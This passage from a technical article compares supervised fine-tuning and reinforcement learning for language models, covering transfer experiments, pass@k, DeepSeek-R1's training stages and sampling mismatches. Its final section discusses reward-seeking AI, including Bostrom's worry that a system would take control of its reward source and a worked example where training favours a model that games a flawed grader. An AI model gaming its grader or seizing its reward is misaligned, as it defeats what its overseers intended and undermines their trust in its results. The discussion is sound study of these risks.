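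They tried two remedies. One was to vary the value of the face cards during training. The other was to replace bare answers with worked reasoning. The scores are for Llama, in per cent:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
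| SFT on reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after some SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Lin and colleagues' table only partly supports their claim that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. On the test that Chu and colleagues used, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied rules alone raised the score from 0% to 6%. Varied rules teach the model to read the value of a face card, but the test also requires calculating with numbers larger than any in training. Worked reasoning brought most of the improvement on this test, even when the training rule never changed.

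In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, renaming the four moves does not change the puzzle. Varied prompts alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's score there from 0% to between 84% and 92% on three sets of unseen names.

The experiment separates the variety of the prompts from the form of the demonstrations, but it separates SFT from RL less cleanly because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had learned each task by RL. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from that model and kept the correct ones, so the SFT data consisted of solutions found through RL. Varied prompts might also have improved RL, but the table has no RL run with them.

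### Restoring what SFT damaged

A third reading of the card-game results is that RL mostly repaired the model it started from. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, followed accuracy under the changed rule throughout SFT and then through RL:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.67 | 17.09 | 19.66 |

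During SFT, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. RL then recovered most of the lost accuracy but didn't exceed the early peak. When SFT had gone on for too long, RL could no longer recover that accuracy, as Chu and colleagues had also found with a badly overfitted checkpoint.

Jin and colleagues also undid much of the damage without RL. They compared the weight matrices before and after training and found that the directions along which each matrix acts had rotated, but how strongly it acts along them had hardly changed. Resetting the strongest 20% of these directions, or resetting the first quarter of the layers, restored 70–80% of the performance under the new rule.

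The paper is an early draft with to-do notes still in the text. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands. If so, Qwen's whole decline and recovery amounts to six hands, which is about the size of the sampling error. Llama's change is larger, and it regained 75% of what it had lost, although the paper reports up to 85%.

The restoration account fits Chu and colleagues' results too, since their RL runs also began from an SFT checkpoint. If that account is right, an SFT run stopped early would be a fairer comparison for RL than a long one. But the figures don't show that RL can only restore lost performance, because they don't measure how far RL would get from the checkpoint at the peak. Jin and colleagues did not vary the source of the samples separately from the reward.

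### From mathematics to other subjects

A harder test of transfer is to train on one subject and test on another. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with RL carried their gains in mathematics further than those trained with SFT. Published models differ in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base themselves on one set of mathematics problems. RL used GRPO with the known answers. SFT used correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, written either with its long "thinking" mode or without it. Each figure is the average of four benchmarks:

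| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, short reasoning | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(These averages come from the individual scores. The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, which its four scores don't support.)

SFT also raised scores on other kinds of reasoning, by about 15 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from a planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 68.6, slightly above RL's 65.4. On programming, SFT with long reasoning lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6. The last column mainly reflects forgetting.

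Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead when the denominator is close to zero. SFT on short reasoning gets +741.5 for other reasoning, compared with +79.6 for RL, because the SFT model learned very little mathematics.

Both methods used the same problems in this comparison, but the SFT text came from another model, and RL also had a reward for every sample. The comparison therefore varied both the source of the samples and the use of a reward. The amount of data usually differs too, because RL draws several responses to each problem and SFT often has only one.

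### Separating source from amount

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied the source and the amount separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other fields. The base model averaged 33.8, and RL raised this to 43.8. For SFT, they took responses either from the finished RL model or from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. One set of runs used a single correct response per problem. Another used about 138,000 responses, as many as RL had sampled:

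| Source of the SFT data | One correct response per problem | As many responses as RL |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

More data added 5.0 points when the RL-trained model generated it, but only 1.8 points when Qwen3-14B did. Training repeatedly on a smaller dataset, with the same total computation, did worse than training on new responses.

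The best mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to be strong evidence that the mixture is better. The standard error from the test questions alone is about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

About 71% of the 138,000 responses had a wrong final answer, yet SFT gave them the same weight as the correct ones. When a model trains on its own samples with constant weights, the average update is zero. But these responses came from a later version of the model, which RL had already improved, so SFT moved the model towards that version. With enough samples, copying the RL-trained model should reproduce most of its abilities, including the ones that transfer. This fits the earlier argument that one could replay an RL run as a supervised dataset, though the best SFT data still depended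 on running RL first.

Part of the gap between the sources may come from the format of the answers. With one response per problem, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's text scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give about 10%. This suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, the averages are 44.7 for RL, 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained model's text and 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's text. RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's text shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0.

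RL also differs from SFT in which problems the model learns from. In GRPO, a problem contributes nothing to learning when all its samples get the same reward, so the model learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and filters the SFT data to close the gap. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that SFT on the roughly 10,000 problems the model had solved at least once during RL generalised better than SFT on about 15,000 problems, and did about as well on mathematics.

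Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help because they contain more rare solution methods. They had a model label the methods used in each response and counted 138 methods. When they removed responses that used rare methods from the training data, the number of MMLU-Pro answers in which the trained model successfully applied those methods fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the model learns rare methods from the data, though counting methods does not measure accuracy.

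They also prove, for a very small transformer, that RL learns all the correct answers to a question equally well, while SFT on data dominated by one answer misses the rare ones. The RL half of the proof starts from a model that gives every correct answer the same probability, and exact gradients keep those probabilities equal. In the earlier example, answer B began twice as likely as C, and the policy gradient widened B's lead. A pretrained model is closer to that example than to the starting model in the proof. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* makes the same assumption as this proof when it proves that copying a teacher's style can cause errors even if every demonstration is correct.

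### The chance of a first success

Better transfer still leaves open whether the model's own samples can teach it anything new. The table gives the chance that a batch contains at least one correct response, for different success rates:

| Success rate | 8 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

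At a success rate of 0.1%, about 94% of batches of 64 samples contain no successful sample to reinforce. Negative weights don't help much, because they only shift probability from the sampled mistakes to all other outputs, most of which are also wrong.

The limit applies to each problem separately. A run with 10,000 such problems would still find a correct response to about 620 of them, and GRPO gives a single correct response in a group of 64 a weight of +7.9. If the problems share a method, learning it from those 620 makes success on the others more likely. A model can therefore improve at a kind of problem even when it has almost no chance of solving any one example, but more samples won't help if its success rate is exactly zero on all of them.

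### What pass@k measures

The percentages in the table are also values of pass@k, with k as the number of samples. To estimate it, researchers usually draw n responses, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains no correct response. With ten responses, one of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

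*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large. Hou and colleagues summarise the conclusion by saying that RL sharpens a model's correct reasoning in mathematics and programming but does not extend what it can do. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions did gain abilities their base models lacked, which suggests that new abilities need outside text.

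An invented case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves every problem in 10% of attempts. After RL, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest:

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

RL has made the model six times as accurate, but the model has also lost solutions it used to find occasionally. The size of this loss depends on the weights given to the training samples. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, pass@256 on MATH fell most after training on correct answers alone, less after GRPO, and not at all after training on wrong answers alone.

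A high pass@k can reflect lucky guesses instead of ability. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Random guessing would get about 23% of AIME problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Base models can make better guesses than that. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Hou and colleagues report that, by this measure, RL did extend the base model's reasoning. The measure requires a reliable judge of reasoning, which is harder to build than a checker for final answers.

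The comparison is more convincing in programming, where a guess rarely passes a good set of tests. Even there, a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts has little practical use unless there is a way to identify it.

### Longer training

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) suggest that earlier experiments stopped RL too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and report that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. They used a KL penalty to keep training stable, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one.

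Replacing the reference model greatly changes where training can end. With a penalty of strength β, the target distribution is proportional to π0 × exp(r/β). If training reaches that target and the developer makes it the new reference, the next target is proportional to π0 × exp(2r/β). After m such rounds, the target is proportional to π0 × exp(mr/β), which is the target for a penalty of β/m. The penalty still limits how far the model can move in each round, but it no longer keeps the model close to the original reference.

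Training a model on one problem also changes its responses to others. Suppose a problem needs two skills, and the model applies each correctly 3% of the time. It solves the problem in 0.09% of attempts, so a batch of 64 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a solution. If training on easier problems raises each skill to 50%, the success rate becomes 25%, and nearly every batch contains a solution. The model can therefore learn from its own samples to solve problems that it hardly ever solved at the start.

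### Combining known skills

Problems from the internet are poor evidence for new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing functions on strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. The model first learned what each function does, then had to work out the result of applying one function to the output of another without seeing their definitions.

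RL on pairs of functions also improved the model on longer chains that it had never trained on. Neither filtered self-training on pairs nor RL on single functions produced the same generalisation. The skill of combining functions carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

Both methods trained on the model's own responses, so the source of the samples doesn't explain why only RL succeeded. More likely causes are how the samples were weighted and how recently they were generated, but the comparison doesn't separate the two. The model gained a new ability in a limited sense, since it already had all the component skills and learned to combine them.

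In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues looked for the limit of this kind of learning. According to Hou and colleagues, the models trained with RL could recombine learned skills but remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues also found that a model can improve from a near-zero success rate if the reward gives partial credit at first. If eight programs all fail but pass between zero and three of ten tests, pass-or-fail scoring treats them alike. Counting the tests passed gives the better programs positive weights, so training can reinforce them before the model writes its first correct program.

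### Mixing expert solutions into RL

When the model never succeeds, a developer can add a solution from elsewhere. LUFFY, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, puts a stronger model's solution into the same GRPO group as the model's own responses. Take a group with seven own responses and one correct expert solution:

| Correct own responses out of 7 | Weight on the expert solution |
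|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 |
| 3 | +1.00 |
| 6 | +0.38 |
| 7 | 0 |

When all seven of the model's own responses to a problem are wrong, the update pushes the model strongly towards imitating the expert. As the model improves, the weight on the expert falls, and it reaches zero when the model always succeeds. The method moves from imitation to reinforcement learning separately on each problem.

The expert's tokens still need an importance ratio, because the model didn't write them. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1, so the ratio is simply the model's own probability π for the token. Its log-likelihood gradient then has a weight proportional to π, which neglects unlikely tokens just as DFT does. LUFFY therefore replaces π by π/(π + γ), where γ is a small constant. Differentiating this gives a weight of γπ/(π + γ)². For γ = 0.1, and leaving out the advantage, the weights are:

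| Model's probability for the token | Plain ratio | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

A token with probability 0.01 now has almost as much weight as one with probability 0.9, instead of a ninetieth as much. This deliberately biases the policy gradient, because an unbiased method would barely learn from the expert.

Another approach gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and lets it finish. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole solution in about 0.1% of attempts, so 64 samples usually contain no success. If the prompt already contains the first seven steps, the success rate is 12.5%, and a batch of eight responses contains a success about 66% of the time. Training can then shorten the given part until the model writes the whole solution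 itself. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) uses such hints and proves that they can remove the exponential growth in the number of samples that plain RL needs as solutions get longer.

ReLIFT, another method from 2025, alternates RL with SFT on solutions to the hardest problems. *Distill Where You Fail* compared it with GRPO and with RSTG, the paper's full method described earlier, which uses both a teacher's solutions and its token scores on the failed problems:

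| Student | Task | GRPO | ReLIFT | RSTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Maths | 51.57 | 52.52 | 55.39 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code | 60.03 | 60.58 | 67.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | 64.94 | 65.05 | 66.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | 71.56 | 80.77 | 82.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 27.41 | 27.17 | 28.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Code | 51.91 | 62.05 | 63.52 |

ReLIFT, which alternates RL and SFT, hardly improved on GRPO in mathematics, with differences of −0.2 to +1.0 points. In programming, it added about 10 points for two of the three students. RSTG beat ReLIFT in every comparison, by 1.3 to 6.5 points, so a teacher's comments on the model's own failures may add something that the teacher's finished solutions don't. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, including how strongly RSTG weights problems that its teacher solves reliably.

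These scores are average accuracy. They show that outside help makes training more effective, but a model could gain several points just by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. A stricter test would take problems the base model fails to solve in a thousand attempts, train one copy with expert solutions and another without, and compare them on new problems of the same kind.

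## What large training runs show

Developers of large models usually alternate between training on demonstrations and training on the model's own samples, and one stage often produces the training text for the next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes this process stage by stage.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. It applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic that a program could check. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

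For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and used four stages:

1. SFT on several thousand worked solutions, which gave a checkpoint called Dev1. R1-Zero wrote the originals, DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and human annotators and another model rewrote them in a conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language (Dev2).
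3. SFT on about 800,000 examples (Dev3). About 600,000 were correct responses sampled from the stage 2 model. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other tasks, and came partly from the training data of an older model. DeepSeek ran this stage on V3-Base again, so the weights from stage 2 were not carried over.
4. Reinforcement learning for another 1,700 steps (R1). Learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness came in only for the last 400 steps, because DeepSeek found that longer training on them could raise the score without improving the answers.

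| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) | Writing (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | First SFT | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | First RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Second SFT | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second RL | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning on 5.3 million responses raised the AIME score of R1-Zero's base model by 62 points. The same base model gained about 43 points from supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions that had been rewritten.

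Dev3 is an even clearer case, because its weights never went through reinforcement learning. It learned by SFT, mostly from text that an RL-trained model had written, and it matched or beat Dev2 on all four tests, though its four-point lead on AIME amounts to little more than one problem out of 30. Hou and colleagues found much the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on the good responses from a reinforcement learning run can recover most of what the RL-trained model learned.

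DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, creating the SFT data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. R1-Zero therefore used more than two-thirds of the total compute, and its direct contribution to R1 was a few thousand demonstrations.

### A smaller model, trained both ways

DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B in two ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The other had only SFT on the 800,000 examples from stage 3:

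| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, RL | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT on R1's data | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The SFT copy scored 25.6 points higher than the RL copy on AIME, although the RL copy was trained on more than six times as many responses. The gap is almost as large when each model answers every question 64 times and only its most common answer is scored, so the RL copy's lower score was not just due to less consistent answers.

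This doesn't mean that a model's own samples are a worse source in general. R1 is about twenty times larger than the 32B model, and its text contained solutions that the smaller model would seldom have found by itself. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. The comparison also excludes the cost of building R1 from the cost of the SFT model. DeepSeek concludes that copying a stronger model is the economical choice for a small one, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

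DeepSeek did not add reinforcement learning to the copy trained on R1's data, though it expected a substantial improvement. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) starts from about that point. Its 8-billion-parameter student had already learned from teachers' responses by SFT, and the developers then continued either with reinforcement learning or with on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores every token the student writes:

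| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 90.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gained more than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the time and also led on the five other benchmarks, though the improvement in pass@64 was a single problem. Both runs trained on the student's own samples, so they differed in how they weighted those samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the time saved to the amount of feedback, since a verifier gives one number per response and a teacher gives one per token.

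That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO beat distillation for all three students in *Distill Where You Fail*. Qwen3's student had already been trained to copy its teachers' responses, which may have made the teachers' scores more useful, but neither paper tests this. The saving also depends on already having a teacher, because training one would take more than 1,800 GPU hours.

### Recipes from 2026

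A survey, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), finds three common patterns among open-weight reasoning models: SFT followed by reinforcement learning, SFT on a teacher's reasoning, and merging the weights of several trained models. Four technical reports, *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and *Limite 1B* (2026), combine these in different orders:

| Report | Order of training |
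|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | SFT, then RL on reasoning, on agent tasks and on general quality, then on-policy distillation |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | SFT and RL for each of several specialist models, then on-policy distillation into one model |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, on-policy distillation, RL |
| *Limite 1B* | Distillation from a teacher, then RL alternating with short rounds of SFT |

(The order for Muse Glimmer follows its numbered list of stages. The sentence that introduces the list puts RL before distillation.)

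In the two largest models, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, reinforcement learning now mainly produces teachers for distillation. DeepSeek-V4 replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialist models. The student writes a response, and a specialist in that subject supplies the training target. GLM-5's teachers are the final checkpoints of its own earlier training stages. Its developers added distillation because training for one objective after another gradually weakened abilities learned in earlier stages. Training a model on its own samples therefore doesn't prevent forgetting when the reward keeps changing, even if it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning would.

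DeepSeek-V4 also changed how the teacher scores a token. Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If training uses only the sampled token, its weight is +0.59 or −1.61, depending on which token the student samples. DeepSeek found that this sampling noise often made training unstable. It now compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which removes the noise at that position.

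The SFT stages have changed too. GLM-5's demonstrations include attempts that contain mistakes, and the developers give the mistaken parts a weight of zero. The model still reads the mistakes, so it learns the corrections that follow, but it doesn't learn to make the mistakes. This partly solves the old problem that demonstrators seldom end up in the situations that a student's mistakes lead to.

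The order of the stages doesn't indicate how much of the training each one accounts for. Of the runs described here, only R1 has sample counts that can be compared across stages. If its last stage kept the earlier batch size, that stage trained on about 870,000 of the model's own samples, close to the 805,000 examples in the SFT stage before it.

These recipes are weak evidence about why training works. Developers usually change the data, the starting checkpoint and the method together, as DeepSeek did between Dev2 and Dev3. They also test their own models. Developers borrow from one another, so agreement between two recipes may only mean that one team read the other's report. Closed laboratories publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell whether the strongest models follow the same order.

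### Samples from older weights

In large reinforcement learning runs, a model trains on samples that are only approximately its own. To train R1, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each. Only the first update used samples from the current weights, and by the last, the weights had changed 15 times since the responses were generated.

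DeepSeek also clipped very loosely, setting ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. A token in a good response kept its weight until it had become 11 times as likely. Tokens in bad responses were never clipped, because the lower bound was 1 − 10 = −9 and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. According to DeepSeek, a lower ε clipped too many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one risked instability.

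Samples are staler in agent tasks. Some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for them would leave processors idle, so GLM-5's developers let one group of processors generate text continuously while another trains. The trainer sends new weights after a set number of updates, even if a response is half finished, so one response can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The system records these versions and drops a response if the oldest is too far behind the current one. For example, with a limit of five versions, it would drop a response that began under version 100 once the trainer reached version 106.

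Interruptions can also bias the samples. Suppose half of a model's responses have 1,000 tokens and half have 10,000, and there is a 5% chance of an interruption every 1,000 tokens. A short response finishes without interruption 95% of the time and a long one about 60% of the time. If the system starts from scratch after each interruption, about 61% of the finished responses will be short. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this bias, and its system avoids it by saving every token and resuming where it stopped. Dropping stale responses could create a similar bias, since long ones are the most likely to be stale.

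GLM-5's agent training corrects for the age of the samples with an importance ratio for each token, and it gives a token no weight if the ratio leaves a set range. PPO excludes fewer tokens. For example, when a token in a bad response has become 1.5 times as likely, GLM-5's training excludes it, but PPO still lowers its probability.

### Two programs, one set of weights

Samples can be off-policy even when the weights are current. Developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with other software, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two give the same token slightly different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order of additions. The order matters because computers round after each addition. To three significant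 digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Small differences can add up over a response. The table shows how far apart the two programs' probabilities for the whole response would be. In the "random" columns each difference is equally likely to go either way, and the figure is one standard deviation:

| Response length | 0.1% per token, always the same way | 0.1% per token, random | 1% per token, random |
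|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 times | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 tokens | 22,000 times | 1.1 times | 2.7 times |
| 32,768 tokens | 170 trillion times | 1.2 times | 6.1 times |

(The last length was the limit for R1's responses during most of its training.) Random differences mostly cancel, so a 0.1% mismatch is harmless unless it is consistently in one direction.

Measurements suggest that rare large differences between the generating and training software's probabilities do more damage than small, common ones. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average gap in each batch, but for a few tokens the gap reached 1.0, with one program giving the token a probability near 1 and the other near 0. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, some tokens had a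 probability above 0.4 in the generating software and about 0.01 in the training software, while the average difference for the other tokens in the same response was around 0.001. One such token changes the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for the whole response by a factor of about 40.

### Instabilities and corrections

LongCat-Next's developers traced collapses in training to these few tokens. Batches with more of them also had larger gradients and a sudden rise in entropy. This is only a correlation, but they also tried several fixes. Some delayed the collapse by a few steps, while strict filtering kept the bad samples out of training.

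GLM-5 provides a cleaner test because its developers changed only one component. For each new token, the model selects 2,048 earlier entries to read. Fast versions of this selection step could return different entries for the same input, so the two programs sometimes read different text. With these versions, performance fell drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning, and entropy dropped sharply instead of rising. A slower version that always returned the same entries solved the problem.

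Most corrections reweight the tokens. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gave it 0.40 with the same weights, and an update has since raised that to 0.44. The mismatch ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 and the usual PPO ratio is 0.44/0.40 = 1.1. Their product, 0.88, is the full correction for that token.

Developers handle extreme ratios differently. *QaRL* (2026) describes one method that caps large ratios and another that rejects the samples. GLM-5's reasoning stage keeps a token's mismatch ratio if it is between 0.5 and 2, and otherwise sets the token's weight to zero. GLM-5's developers call this stage "entirely on-policy", but they still needed the correction. LongCat-Next's bad tokens, with a ratio of about 0.025, would get no weight under GLM-5's rule.

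*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that these corrections, like PPO's ratios, ignore the text before each token. Another approach is to make the two programs agree in the first place. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways, including low-level code that gives identical results in both and a number format with finer rounding. In models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the trainer can also reuse the generating software's choices of subnetworks.

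A likely cause of these collapses is the combination of signed weights with samples the model would rarely write. Such samples can't explain the collapses alone, because SFT trains on demonstrations much further from the model and usually remains stable. But negative weights can keep lowering the probability of text the model no longer produces, with no natural stopping point. Reinforcement learning also feeds any damage back into the next batch of samples. *Limite 1B* reports that its training became unstable under a high learning rate and very stale samples, which would strengthen both effects. Its developers responded by returning to short rounds of SFT and averaging the model parameters from before and after each round.

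## What the weighted-likelihood view implies about reward and goals

People have long worried that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that such a system, once intelligent enough, would tend to take control of whatever supplies its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what reward does during training. His objection starts from the update formula, so it is a good test of how much we can learn from the formula about a trained model's goals.

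### Reward as a multiplier on the learning rate

Let η be the learning rate. With plain gradient ascent, one sampled response y changes the parameters as follows:

new θ = old θ + η × R × ∇log π(y | x)

The reward and the learning rate appear only as a product. A response with a reward of 2 therefore changes the model exactly as SFT on the same response would at twice the learning rate. Turner accordingly describes reward as, roughly, a control on the learning rate for each sample. (In PPO and GRPO, the multiplier is the advantage.)

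In practice, only the ratios between weights matter much. Developers usually train with an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so doubling every weight in a run leaves the steps almost unchanged.

From here, Turner's argument goes as follows:

1. Reward enters training only as a multiplier. The model doesn't receive it as an input, and it arrives after the response is finished.
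2. A positive multiplier strengthens whatever computation in the network produced the response, mainly in similar contexts.
3. What the model comes to pursue therefore depends on which computations were at work when it earned reward.
4. Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if they were already helping to choose actions.
5. So the fact that someone trained a model by "reinforcement learning" is not evidence that the model seeks reward.

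Turner gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for putting trash in a bin. Its network is presumably representing trash and bins as it does this, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and pick it up. Suppose the robot later works out that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. Training has never strengthened a tendency to press that button, so the knowledge alone gives the robot no motive to press it. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, and this robot would make the opposite choice.

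Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as much as it selects for high reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right, which had always worked in training, instead of looking for the coin.

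Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they require the learner to keep trying every action. Real runs don't do this, and the size of an action's reward makes no difference if the model never tries it. For example, if a model had a one-in-a-billion chance per response of interfering with its reward, a run with 5.3 million responses, like R1-Zero's, would have about a 0.5% chance of containing even one attempt.

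### One update and the model it produces

Under the update formula, a response with a given weight changes the model in the same way no matter who wrote it. Supervised training on a record of a reinforcement learning run could therefore give a model the same goals as the run itself. This is one reason not to assume that a method is safer because it is called "supervised learning" rather than "reinforcement learning".

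The formula does not specify which computations produced the response. Suppose two models give the same correct program with the same token probabilities. One produced it by inferring what the user needed, the other by predicting what the tests would check. The update to their output scores is identical. But the chain rule passes that update back through each network's own activations, so their parameters can change in quite different ways. The first model may become better at serving users and the second better at predicting tests, even though both were trained on the same text with the same reward.

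The third and fourth steps of Turner's argument therefore depend on facts about the network that are not in any formula for the loss. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning can combine a pretrained model's abilities into the pursuit of goals, but regards this as something to establish by experiment.

### Selection by outcome

Critics accept the weighted-likelihood formula but object that it describes only a single training step. Over thousands of steps, behaviour that earns more reward displaces behaviour that earns less.

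Suppose a model sometimes does what the user meant and sometimes does whatever the grader checks. If both approaches always earn the same reward, training favours neither. But if the grader is wrong on 5% of problems, and only the second approach earns reward on those, the average rewards are 0.95 and 1. After 100 rounds of reweighting by reward, the second approach becomes about 170 times as common relative to the first as it was at the start.

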